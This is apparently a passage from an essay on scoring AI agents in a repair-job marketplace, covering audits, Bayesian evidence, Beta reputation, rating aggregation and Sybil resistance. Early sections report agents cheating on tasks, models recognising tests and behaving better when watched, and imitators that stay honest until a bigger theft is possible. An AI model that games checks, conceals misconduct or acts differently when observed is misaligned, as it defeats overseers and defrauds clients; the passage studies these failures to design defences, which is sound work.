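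Discarding the doubtful cases doesn't solve the problem. When METR did so, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left, and the estimate became 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. In a reputation system, discarding them would also help agents that cheat, because an agent that cheated on every repair it couldn't do would keep a clean record containing only the repairs it could do. An agent caught cheating should therefore get a failure for that job and a separate mark for misconduct.

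Some cheating will still go undetected. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this model's misconduct was overt, because that suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A marketplace that punishes only the cheating it detects gives the principals who choose and instruct its agents a similar incentive to hide cheating.

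### Tests that agents recognise

The marketplace could look for hidden misconduct by posting a fake repair job with customer data left unprotected and checking whether the agent copies the data. An agent that leaves the data alone has behaved well, but if it recognised the job as a test, the marketplace learns little about what it would do with a real client's data.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

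These scores measure whether models can tell tests from real use when asked directly. They don't show how often a model considers this unprompted, or whether it then changes its behaviour. The real-use transcripts also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's traffic. Li and colleagues do cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed, so recognising a test can affect how a model behaves.

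A marketplace can't conclude that an agent failed to recognize a test just because the agent never mentioned it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model says it is being tested during evaluations and in ordinary use, but warns that a model may be aware without saying so. Disguising tests better helps only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models don't yet do in practice, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. For example, an unknown repair agent that suddenly receives a $20,000 job on a payment system has good reason to suspect a test.

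An agent's recognising a test weakens evidence of its skill less than evidence of its honesty. An agent that repairs a difficult fault in an obvious test without cheating can repair difficult faults. But an imitator has every reason to behave well when it knows someone is watching, so good conduct in a recognised test is almost as likely from an imitator as from a trustworthy agent and does little to tell them apart. Bad conduct can also be hard to interpret, since an agent may break a rule in a simulation because it believes no one will be hurt.

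### Grading the evidence

Because checks differ so much, the record has to include the method as well as the outcome. Chishti and colleagues propose "verification regimes", which specify which properties a checker assesses, how, and what counts as success. Each check adds an entry with the agent, task, regime, outcome, strength of the check and date, plus a field for later disputes or penalties. A client can then look up how many tasks of a certain kind an agent has completed under a certain standard of checking.

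In an example from one proposal, two agents bid to audit a financial program that handles $10 million. One has done 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate under automated tests, and ten security jobs that only automated scanners have checked. The other has done far fewer debugging jobs, but expert reviewers have examined 30 of its security audits and found 85% successful. The proposed system would favour the second agent because expert reviews of security audits are more informative for this job than a long record of debugging.

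The proposal is conceptual, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to measure the strength of a check. They rank static analysis (inspecting code without running it) below automated tests, and tests below expert review. A single ranking can hide which of the four things a checker established. For example, an expert may review a repair thoroughly without learning which model wrote it.

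The repair market could instead grade each act by what the checks established together:

- **Grade 0, unverified.** Nobody independent has established both occurrence and result.
- **Grade 1, result checked.** An independent client confirms the job, and that client's report or tests support the result.
- **Grade 2, independently tested.** A checker whom neither the agent nor the client chose has confirmed the result with tests the agent hadn't seen, and has evidence of which configuration did the work.
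- **Grade 3, conduct checked.** The act meets grade 2, and the checker has also examined logs of how the agent did the work.

An act gets the highest grade whose conditions it fully meets, so a cryptographic proof of authorship can't make up for an untested repair. The checker's findings go in the record separately from the grade, because a grade 3 audit that uncovers cheating is strong evidence against the agent.

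The forty jobs done by the farmer's best agent stay at grade 0 unless the farmer can persuade the marketplace that the clients who ordered them are independent. The honest newcomer's jobs reach grade 1 if its clients have identified themselves to the marketplace, which requires nothing from the newcomer. But its real work for clients who insist on anonymity won't count unless the marketplace checks some of that work itself.

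### Sampling ordinary work

The best evidence of how an agent behaves in ordinary work is a sample of that work, chosen without warning. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that simulating ordinary use before a model's release can give a better estimate of how often it will misbehave in practice than conventional tests, though those tests remain necessary for rare and dangerous situations. A marketplace that has real jobs can inspect those instead of simulating them.

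The marketplace should choose which jobs to audit at random after delivery, so that the agent does every job without knowing whether anyone will inspect it. Agents would have to submit a sealed log with each job, because a principal could otherwise alter the logs once it heard about the audit. Clients would agree when posting a job that an auditor might see the relevant code, and those with secret code could opt out and accept a lower grade. However, if agents could tell which clients had opted out, they might misbehave only on those clients' jobs.

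Suppose the marketplace audits 5% of its $20 repairs, and each audit costs $50. This adds an average of $2.50 to each job, or 12.5% of its price. If all forty jobs of the farmer's best agent are staged, there is an 87% chance that the marketplace audits at least one of them. To detect that the job was staged, the auditor has to check that the client and its software are real, as well as that the repair works.

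Occasional misconduct is much harder to find. An agent that cheats on one job in ten will cheat four times in forty jobs, and the chance that the sample includes any of those four is only about 19%. After 400 jobs, that chance rises to 87%. The marketplace could audit larger jobs more often, since undetected cheating does more harm there, as long as it still audits some small ones.

One-cent services have to be sampled at a much lower rate. A $1 check on one payment in a thousand adds a tenth of a cent per payment, or 10% of the price. An agent with 50,000 payments would then have about fifty audited acts, and only those should count as verified. Crediting all 50,000 would reward volume, which is the easiest thing for someone farming reputation to produce.

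### Recording unverified acts at zero weight

An unverified success should get no weight, even when it is probably genuine, because a farmer could buy credit at any fixed positive weight by posting enough feedback. If a marketplace counted an unverified act as one hundredth of a verified one, a farmer who could post feedback at Base's median cost of $0.0027 would pay $0.27 for the equivalent of a verified repair. A cap on the total credit from unverified acts would limit the damage, but farmers would reach it at once, while honest newcomers were still looking for clients.

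The marketplace should still keep unverified entries, because an auditor may later confirm one, which can then count in full. An unverified complaint can prompt an audit even though it doesn't lower the agent's standing by itself, and a complete list of jobs makes it harder for an agent to submit only its successes for checking. Old entries can also expose farming. Xiong and colleagues found the 80 wallets with matching behaviour only because the registry had kept their worthless feedback.

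Clients may see "5,000 jobs" and overlook the word "unverified" beside it. Xiong and colleagues suggest showing separate counts for feedback with evidence and feedback without it. The repair market could go further and leave unverified acts out of its search results and rankings, while still showing them to anyone who opens the full record.

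## How much one good act should count as evidence

An unverified act deserves no weight because an agent farming reputation can produce one as easily as an honest agent can. A verified act, such as a sound repair, counts in an agent's favour only to the extent that trustworthy agents are more likely to do it than untrustworthy ones. The *likelihood ratio* measures this as the probability that a trustworthy agent would do the act divided by the probability that an untrustworthy one would. The price of the job and the client's admiration for the work matter only if they change one of those probabilities.

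Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, the client multiplies the odds that the agent is trustworthy by the likelihood ratio of what the agent has just done.

Suppose the repair market contains two kinds of agent. Careful agents succeed at 99% of ordinary jobs and careless ones at 90%. A client who thinks a new agent is equally likely to be either starts with odds of 1 to 1. One success multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which raises the probability that the agent is careful from 50% to 52.4%. One failure multiplies them by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, which cuts the probability to 9.1%. It takes about 24 successes to cancel one failure, because 1.1 to the 24th power is roughly 10.

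A failure reveals much more than a success about whether an agent is careful. Careless agents usually succeed too, but they fail ten times as often as careful ones.

Small pieces of evidence still add up. Forty successes without a failure raise the odds that the newcomer is careful to about 45 to 1, a probability of 97.8%. If the client knew that only one newcomer in ten was careful, the same forty successes would raise the probability to 83%.

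"Trustworthy" can mean competent or honest, and an act can be good evidence of one but no evidence of the other. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides, task by task, whether to delegate to an AI agent, and who holds separate beliefs about the agent's ability and honesty. In the repair market, an imitator does ordinary jobs as well as an honest agent of equal skill. A successful date repair therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for care and about 1 for honesty.

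### Estimating a success rate

Real agents don't come in two neat kinds. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method that allows for any success rate between 0 and 100%. It uses a beta distribution, a curve that describes how plausible each possible rate is, and reports the curve's average. If the client considers every rate equally plausible at the start, then after *r* successes and *s* failures the expected success rate is:

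(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Each success adds less than the one before it:

| Successes so far, with no failures | Expected success rate | Effect of one more success | Effect of a failure instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | +16.7 points | −16.7 points |
| 1 | 0.667 | +8.3 points | −16.7 points |
| 10 | 0.917 | +0.6 points | −7.1 points |
| 100 | 0.990 | +0.01 points | −1.0 point |

After 100 successful jobs, a failure moves the estimate about 100 times as far as another success would. The method therefore produces the same imbalance as the two-type calculation, without anyone deciding how severely to punish failure.

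The model remains in use for AI agents. *MiniRep* (2026) includes it as a baseline for weighting agents in a debate with one another, and lets a partly good answer count as a fraction of a success and a fraction of a failure. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, use a version of it in Cairn, a platform where agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Cairn also pulls scores based on little evidence towards the middle. One perfect rating lifts a new agent to 0.542 instead of 0.667, and ten lift it to about 0.82 instead of 0.917. These figures ignore the fading of old ratings. The adjustment limits the harm from one false rating, but a new agent's score then understates the success rate a client should expect from the evidence.

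A simpler formula can go badly wrong by ignoring failures. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in September, scores agents out of 1,000 on their last 90 days, with up to 400 points for browser tasks and 600 for paid jobs. It multiplies the success rate by a volume factor so that one lucky success cannot produce a high score, which is a sensible aim. But below 100 browser tasks or 50 paid jobs, the number attempted cancels out of the calculation. Each success then adds 4 points for a browser task or 12 for a paid job, and failures do not lower the score.

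An agent with forty successful paid jobs gets 480 points whether it has no failures or ten. The Beta model gives it an expected success rate of 97.6% with no failures and 78.8% with ten.

### The starting assumption

In the Beta model, the first success raised the expected success rate from 50% to 66.7%. In the two-type calculation, the client began by assuming that the agent was equally likely to succeed 99% or 90% of the time, and the first success raised the expected rate only from 94.5% to 94.7%. The repair was the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the client assumed beforehand.

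A flat start makes little sense in a market where most agents succeed at most jobs. The "+ 1" and "+ 2" in its formula credit each newcomer with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, but a designer can choose other numbers. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), which scores agents on whether their reports of misconduct prove valid, uses two imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. A new reporter therefore starts at 2/3, and a first valid report raises its score by only about 8 percentage points, to 3/4. Because 2/3 is also the threshold at which a report triggers a check, a new reporter can trigger one alone.

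The repair market could base its starting assumption on how past newcomers performed. If they typically succeeded at 94.5% of their early jobs, the marketplace can start each new agent at that rate and give the assumption the weight of, say, 20 jobs. One success then raises the estimate to 94.8%, and one failure lowers it to 90%. After forty clean jobs the estimate is 98.2%, close to the 97.6% that a flat start would produce. The starting assumption largely determines how much the first job changes the client's estimate, but it has little effect on the estimate after forty jobs.

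The marketplace should take this average from everyone who has entered, including agents that left after a few bad jobs, because an average of only those that stayed would be too high. The weight should depend on how much newcomers differ. If nearly all of them succeed at about the same rate, you learn little about any of them from one more result, but if some are excellent and others very poor, the first few jobs are informative. As *The Confidence Game* points out, a user who keeps a task instead of delegating it learns nothing about the agent that would have done it, so an agent whose starting score is too low to get hired never produces the evidence that would correct it.

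### Clean records and rare disasters

An agent with a high expected success rate can still have serious failures too often to ignore. If it fails with probability ε on each job, the chance of *N* clean jobs in a row is (1 − ε) to the power *N*. That chance is 5% when ε is about 3/*N*, so *N* clean jobs in a row rule out failure rates above about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. By this rule, it takes about 300 clean jobs to put the failure rate below 1%.

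*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the exact calculation to criticise systems that let an agent act unsupervised after ten approved actions. At 95% confidence, ten clean results cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Ruling out failure rates of 5%, 2% or 0.5% takes 59, 149 or 598 clean results, respectively. The forty good repairs in the running example cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 7.2%.

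After ten clean jobs, the Beta model with a flat start gives an expected success rate of 0.917, so the chance that the eleventh job fails is 8.3%. A client who wants to know what to expect from the next job can use that average. The 25.9% bound is for a client who wants to know how bad the agent could plausibly be. Such bounds are easy to misread as the chance that the next job fails.

Showing that an agent avoids rare disasters takes an impractical number of jobs. A client who wants to know that an agent will wipe a database less than once in 10,000 jobs would need to see about 30,000 clean jobs. An agent that does forty a month would need more than 62 years to complete them. Two hundred agents with the same configuration could complete them in about four months, but their pooled record would be evidence only about dangers that come from that configuration. Protection against such disasters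 has to come mainly from limits on what an agent can access.

Even 300 clean jobs may be weaker evidence than they seem. Taneja and Weber warn that if a person reviews every action and blocks the bad ones, a clean history is partly evidence about the reviewer. It cannot show how often the agent will fail once the review stops. A low failure rate per action can also add up to a high risk over time. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

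### When one act deserves a lot of weight

Suppose a client who owes $500 pays $5,500 by mistake, and the agent returns the extra $5,000 before the client notices. Assume that a trustworthy agent has a 95% chance of doing this and an imitator has a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, which raises the probability that the agent is trustworthy from 50% to 90.5%.

This one act is as strong evidence as about 24 ordinary successes. It is also better evidence of honesty than any number of them, since an imitator would have made the 24 repairs too. Keeping the money would be even stronger evidence, but of dishonesty. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.90, or 1/18, which would cut the probability that the agent is honest to 5.3%.

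Returning the $5,000 overpayment is evidence of honesty because an imitator loses that money by returning it. But the imitator may see the loss as an investment. If it hopes to get a job where it can steal customer data worth $10,000, returning the money is profitable whenever it raises the chance of getting that job by more than 50 percentage points. An imitator that reasons this way returns the money as reliably as an honest agent, and the ratio falls to 0.95/0.95, or 1. The same happens if the imitator suspects that the marketplace staged the overpayment as a test. Returning $5,000 is therefore evidence that the agent isn't a thief who would settle for $5,000, but it does little to rule out a thief who is waiting for more.

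The designer rarely knows which kind of imitator to expect. If the two cases seem equally likely, the designer should average the imitator's probabilities of returning the money, 0.10 and 0.95, and divide 0.95 by the result. The ratio is 1.8, which is about as much evidence as six ordinary successes. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 5.25, which is far too high.

An agent that imitates honesty while waiting for a chance to cheat may have more to gain as its reputation improves. In a simplified case of the model by Gatta and colleagues, a better reputation brings an agent more business, and under some conditions this increases the temptation to cheat by raising the gain from betrayal faster than the value of staying honest. Higher fees for honest work reduce that temptation. Returning an overpayment may therefore deserve less credit when an agent is about to qualify for $20,000 jobs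 than when it has no such prospect.

Jøsang and Ismail recount an early example from eBay, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. The buyer grew suspicious just before the purchase. Two of the men had good ratings, partly from praising each other and partly from honest sales. Those sales were real, but sellers planning a fraud had good reason to make them.

Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answer correctly for a while and then always answer wrongly. Cairn's scoring method caught 95% of them within the period simulated, but it could catch them only after they had started answering wrongly.

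A large fixed bonus for returning overpayments would also encourage people to stage them if the marketplace published it. An agent's operator could have a client it controls overpay by $5,000, let the agent return the money, and lose only the transfer fees. Returning an overpayment deserves special credit only if the client was independent, the mistake was real and the agent had no good reason to expect a reward.

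### Difficulty, price and the quality of the check

Difficult work seems to deserve more credit than easy work, and often does, but what matters is whether difficulty separates good agents from bad ones. In the following table, the success rates are invented and the multipliers follow from them:

| Job | Careful agents succeed | Careless agents succeed | A success multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
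|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 99.9% | 99% | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 90% | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Nearly impossible | 1% | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One success at the hard job counts as much as between eleven and twelve successes at an ordinary job. Success at the nearly impossible job counts for nothing, because it was luck. The very easy job is a poor way to build a reputation, since it takes about ten successes to equal one at an ordinary job, but a failure does just as much damage.

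These weights remove most of the reward for choosing easy work. Stone lists choosing easy tasks among the known ways to game SwarmScore, whose formula doesn't account for difficulty. The repair market could estimate difficulty from its audited jobs by dividing established agents into those with few failures and those with many, then comparing how often each group succeeds at a given kind of repair.

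A job's price is a poor substitute for its difficulty when weighting feedback. Jøsang and Ismail suggest that feedback from more valuable transactions could carry more weight, so that trivial sales do not dominate a rating. If every $20 counted as one success, a single successful $20,000 repair would count as 1,000 and give a new agent an expected success rate of 99.9%. Yet one success cannot rule out even a 95% failure rate. Weighting by price would also do little to stop an agent that farms reputation by buying from itself, since it can pay itself $20,000 as easily as $20.

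A good act on a higher-priced job should count for more only if the job was harder or the agent had more to gain by cheating. An agent that had unmonitored access to valuable customer data and left it alone has resisted a temptation that isn't present in a $20 date repair.

A success also counts for less when the check on it is weak. Chishti and colleagues would weight each result by the strength of its verification, and Cairn suggests full weight for a rating based on direct use and half weight for one based on inspection alone. If the marketplace knows how often its checks go wrong, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate the weights instead of relying on judgement. Suppose automated tests pass 30% of bad repairs. A careful agent then passes 99.3% of the time and a careless one 93%, so a pass is 1.07 times as likely from the careful agent. That makes a pass count for about 0.7 of a fully checked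 success.

Wrongly rejecting good work damages the evidence more. If the same tests also reject 2% of good repairs, a failed test multiplies the odds that an agent is careful by about 0.30 instead of 0.10. Many of the careful agents' few failures are then the tests' mistakes, so a failure is much weaker evidence of carelessness. A marketplace can restore most of the lost information by having someone recheck every failed repair, which takes little work because failures are uncommon.

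### Repeated jobs and other kinds of work

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that each result is new evidence. Jøsang and Ismail make the same assumption when they add up feedback, and note that nobody may count the same feedback twice. Counting forty repairs of the same date fault separately comes close to doing that. Once an agent has a working method for the fault, the next 39 successes mostly confirm that the method still works.

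Statisticians handle such cases with the correlation ρ between results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. A run of *n* similar jobs is then worth roughly this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the forty date repairs count as about eight independent jobs, and no amount of repetition can bring the total above ten. This ceiling helps against reputation farmers, who find it easiest to repeat one job many times. It also affects honest specialists, but they should still have strong evidence for the work they specialise in, because a client with the same date fault wants to know whether the known method works.

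A cruder rule may be good enough where nobody can measure the correlation. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), AI agents negotiate repeatedly and update their trust in one another with a version of the Beta model. Each episode that provides any evidence adds one unit, however much happened in it, and an agent counts each distinct event only once. The repair market could likewise count a batch of identical repairs for one client as one unit of evidence.

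Evidence about honesty is even more redundant. When an agent is only imitating an honest one, its forty good repairs all follow from a single decision to behave well for now, so they count as closer to one observation than to forty when judging whether it will betray someone.

A client also has to use an agent's record to judge how it will do on work it has not yet done. Suppose that 60% of agents that are careful with date faults are also careful with payment systems, compared with 40% of those that are careless with dates. A client who initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be careful or careless with dates would put the chance that it is careful with payments at 50%. Forty successful date repairs would raise that to just under 60%, but even 4,000 could not raise it above 60%, because skill with dates is only partly correlated with skill with payments.

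In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) compared the skills of 14 agents that had attempted the same 168 tasks in everyday apps. Different agents were best at phone, payment and music tasks. Picking the best agent for each app would have given a success rate of 54.2%, compared with 48.8% for the best single agent. The gain was modest because agents good with one app tended to be good with others. In simulations with very little evidence about each skill, also counting an agent's results on related skills led to better choices.

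Borrowing evidence from other kinds of task can also be dangerous. Xia and Wang let an agent with a perfect score on note-taking and no record on phone tasks compete for phone work. Note-taking results counted for only a tenth as much as phone results, but one fabricated note-taking success was enough to win the work. Their method takes a weighted average of the agent's results, and the average of a single result equals that result whatever its weight, so neither a smaller weight nor a limit on the number of borrowed results helps. Refusing to borrow for agents without direct experience stopped this attack, though Xia and Wang warn that an attacker can get around the rule with some effort.

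In the Beta model with a flat starting assumption, one success borrowed from another kind of work, at a tenth of the normal weight, raises the estimate for phone work from 0.50 to just 0.52. A thousand borrowed successes would still raise it to 0.99, so the marketplace also needs to cap the total credit that one kind of work can lend to another. Chishti and colleagues take the stricter position that debugging results should not count at all towards security audits. Similar strictness is reasonable for a $20,000 repair to a payment system, because date repairs could add little evidence and a mistake could be expensive.

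### Whether one act can reveal character

This arithmetic may seem to miss what matters. Someone who hands back $5,000 that nobody would have missed has shown what sort of person they are, and it feels odd to measure that in date repairs. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, argue that people often judge an act mainly by what it reveals about whoever did it. In one experiment they describe, participants preferred paying one executive an extra $1 million in salary to hiring another who had asked for a $40,000 marble table. In another, people thought a man who beat his girlfriend's cat had acted less immorally than a man who beat his girlfriend, but judged him more cold-hearted.

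According to Uhlmann and colleagues, people find an act especially revealing if it is rare or extreme, requires a sacrifice, is done quickly and easily, or has no other obvious motive. *Flexible Diagnosticity in Person Impression Formation* (2026) likewise holds that impressions depend strongly on how well the observed behaviour distinguishes one kind of person from another.

Much of this agrees with the likelihood ratio. An imitator is less likely to do a good act that requires a sacrifice, and more likely to do one that could serve an ulterior motive. Uhlmann and colleagues report that people consider bad acts more telling than good ones because a good act may have such a motive, as when someone gives to charity only to make a good impression. The psychologists Skowronski and Carlston proposed in 1987 that the pattern depends on the trait. Dishonest people often act honestly, so an honest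 act is much weaker evidence than a theft. For ability, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because capable people sometimes fail but incapable people seldom succeed at something hard. The hard repair in the table above fits this pattern, since a success triples the odds and a failure only halves them.

The two approaches differ on how to treat rare acts. Sending a poem with every repair is unusual, but an imitator could do it just as easily, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Speed and apparent feeling are also poor evidence of an AI agent's character, because a language model can produce a quick, moving apology whether or not its principal intends to pay the refund.

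Uhlmann and colleagues explain how people judge character, but that doesn't show the judgements are accurate. They do cite evidence that cruelty to animals predicts later antisocial behaviour. A marketplace would need the same kind of evidence about overpayments, which it could gather by following agents that returned them and agents that kept them, and counting how many in each group later betrayed a client. Until then, it should give a striking act the cautious ratio of about 1.8 rather than 9.5. Judging character also assumes that the act came from something lasting in the agent, which may be gone once the principal has replaced the model.

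These problems would remain if AI clients weighed the evidence themselves. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a game in which agents could spend a coin to check a partner's answer or save the coin and risk a fatal mistake. They checked a reliable partner less and less, but one early failure largely prevented this. Two failures in a row also caused much more lasting suspicion than two spread apart, even though the spread-out failures included more recent evidence. The agents were not simply counting evidence, though consecutive failures can reasonably suggest that something has changed. A marketplace that wants its clients to treat agents consistently should therefore show clients a calculated estimate for the kind of job on offer and the number of independent jobs it is based on.

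## Combining reports from many raters

The estimate a marketplace shows its clients depends on reports from many raters, some of whom are careless, biased or secretly working for the agent. The simplest way to combine their reports is to average them, as ERC-8004's registry does. An average is easy to explain and treats every rater alike, but this equal treatment also makes it easy to manipulate.

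### How many false ratings move an average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, on a scale whose maximum is *V*, and it needs a mean of *t* to qualify for better jobs. Its existing ratings add up to *nm*. If a farmer adds *k* ratings of *V*, the new mean is (*nm* + *kV*) / (*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *k* gives the number of false ratings the farmer needs:

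*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (*V* − *t*)

An agent with four ratings that average 80 out of 100 needs four more top ratings (4 × 10 / 10) to reach 90. On Base, where a rating typically costs $0.0027, the farmer would pay about one cent for all four. A single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent past 90 on all three networks that Xiong and colleagues studied.

Raising the threshold to 99 would increase the number of false ratings needed from four to 76, but all 76 would cost only 21 cents. The higher threshold would also make it harder for honest agents to qualify, since one whose first client gave it 80 would need nineteen perfect ratings in a row to reach 99.

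It can take even fewer false ratings to lower a good score than to raise one. If an agent's forty ratings average 95, a competitor can bring the average below 90 with three zeros. Raising the average from 85 to 90 would take twenty false 100s. The Beta model's expected success rate is also a kind of average, so false reports distort it in the same way.

### Medians, trimmed means and caps

Statisticians often deal with extreme values by using the median, the middle rating when the ratings are sorted. They can also use a trimmed mean, the average after discarding the highest and lowest ratings. A marketplace could instead limit how much each rater contributes to the combined rating.

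The table below compares these methods under two attacks. In the first, an agent has honest ratings of 70, 80, 80 and 90, and the farmer adds 100s until the score reaches 90. In the second, an agent has forty honest ratings of 95, and a competitor adds zeros until the score falls below 90. In each attack, one principal posts all the false ratings, each from a new account.

| Method | False 100s needed to reach 90 | False zeros needed to fall below 90 |
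|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 3 | 40 |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom quarter | 3 | 15 |
| Average with one vote per account | 4 | 3 |
| Average with one vote per principal | Impossible | Impossible |

The median and the trimmed mean make sabotage much harder when there are many honest ratings. But with only four honest ratings, they make inflation slightly easier than the plain average does. The false 100s leave the honest 70 at the low end of the list, where trimming discards it and how low it is doesn't affect the median.

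Neither a median nor a trimmed mean suits a record of successes and failures. An agent that fails at two jobs in five still has a median result of "success". If an agent fails 5% of the time, discarding the bottom tenth of its results removes every failure. A marketplace could use a median for qualities rated on a scale, such as how clearly an agent communicates, but it should count every verified failure.

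One vote per account stops an enthusiastic client from posting a thousand reports, but it doesn't stop a farmer who opens a thousand accounts. Suppose ten independent clients give the farmer's agent an average of 80, and fifty clients the farmer controls give it 100. With one vote per account, the agent scores 96.7. With one vote per principal, it scores 81.8, and the farmer can raise that only by recruiting other principals or hiding its link to the fifty clients.

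Giving each principal one vote also discards information from honest clients, because a client that has hired an agent 200 times knows more about it than a client that has hired it once. The formula used earlier for repeated jobs is a compromise. If the correlation between one client's reports is 0.1, its 200 reports count as about 9.6 independent ones.

### Honest raters who follow one another

Reports from separate principals may still depend on one another. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomised experiment on a news website where users voted comments up or down. They gave some new comments an artificial upvote, gave others an artificial downvote, and left the rest alone. The artificial upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. Other users tended to correct the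 artificial downvotes, which had no comparable lasting effect.

The experiment was about people's opinions of comments, whereas raters of software repairs have firmer facts to judge by. But it suggests a farmer may need only one early false rating if honest raters then copy it. A marketplace can reduce copying by hiding an agent's existing ratings from clients until they have submitted their own. It can also ask clients specific questions, such as whether the fault came back within a week.

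Two AI evaluators that run the same model may also agree because both miss the same fault, even if neither sees the other's report. If ten such evaluators' reports have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they count as only about 1.8 independent reports. A marketplace that wants an independent second opinion should therefore choose an evaluator that uses a different model or a different kind of test.

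### Why counting raters fails when names are free

One vote per principal works only if the marketplace knows which accounts belong together. Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Networks without such an authority often protect themselves through redundancy, such as asking several computers the same question, but this fails if one party secretly runs most of the computers.

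One of these assumptions is that all participants have similar resources. If they did, the network could require every identity to solve a difficult puzzle at the same time, and a party with ten identities would have to do ten times the work. In practice, a farmer can rent more computers.

A central authority solves the problem only if it can make sure that each party gets a single certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for this, and that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person. An open registry such as ERC-8004 has nobody to do the checking. The alternative is to let anyone create identities and calculate reputation so that extra ones add little.

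### Trust that starts from known parties

A client can give weight to a stranger's report if someone the client already trusts has had good dealings with that stranger. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied this idea to file-sharing networks, where malicious users were distributing fake files. Each participant scores every other participant by the number of good downloads from it minus the number of bad ones, with negative scores set to zero. It then divides each score by the total, so that its scores add up to 1. A participant who has made a thousand downloads therefore has no more trust to assign than one who has made ten.

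EigenTrust then passes trust along these links repeatedly. Let *t* be the list of everyone's current scores, *C* the table of how each participant divides its trust, and *p* a list that shares a total of 1 among a few *pre-trusted* participants, such as the network's founders. Each round calculates:

new *t* = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*

Each participant passes most of their trust to those they have had good dealings with, and a fraction *a* of all trust returns to the pre-trusted participants.

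Suppose A is pre-trusted and gives all its trust to B, an honest agent. B gives 90% of its trust to A and 10% to X, a farmer's agent that once did B a good job. X and its second identity, Y, trust only each other. If *a* is 0.2, the scores develop as follows:

| | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 |
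| Final scores | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The farmer ends up with about 15% of the trust, and would get no more by adding 2,000 identities behind X. Without the return to A, trust would keep passing from B to the farmer's identities and never come back, until they held all of it.

Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted participant may belong to a malicious group, and they suggest choosing very few. In their simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads even when malicious users working together made up 70% of the network.

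EigenTrust is less suitable for deciding how large a job an agent may take. Its scores are relative, so two agents with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre. It also replaces negative results with zero, so it treats an agent that has cheated a client ten times like one the client has never met. Finally, it assumes that those who supply good files also give honest opinions, but an agent that repairs code well might still sell its recommendations.

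*Maximum flow* also starts from a known party, but it measures trust in a fixed unit such as money. Each link has a capacity, and an agent's rating is the largest total that can flow from the client to that agent.

Suppose a client has paid agent A $100 and agent B $50, and uses these amounts as the capacities. A has paid the honest agent C $80 and the farmer's agent X $30, while B has paid C $60 and X $40. C can receive $80 through A but only $50 through B, because the client's link to B limits the flow, so its rating is $130. X can receive $30 through A and $40 through B, so its rating is $70. The farmer can create Y and record a payment of $1 million from X to Y, but Y's rating will still be only $70 because all flow to Y has to pass through X.

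### What the theorems rule out

The calculations that produced these ratings treat some participants differently from others. A *symmetric* reputation function, by contrast, scores participants only by their positions in the pattern of dealings, regardless of their names. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, except useless ones such as a function that gives everyone the same score.

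A farmer could build a false copy of the whole market, with a fake agent for each real one and a fake payment for each real payment. Because the copy has the same structure as the original, a symmetric function must give the farmer's copy of the best agent the same score as the best agent itself. So no score that counts everyone's reports equally can be Sybil-proof if anyone can create identities and dealings between them.

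Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which *asymmetric* functions, which start from a particular participant, can be Sybil-proof. They used two tests. A function passes the value test if none of an attacker's extra identities can score higher than the attacker could alone. It passes the rank test if none of these identities can overtake an agent that the attacker couldn't overtake alone.

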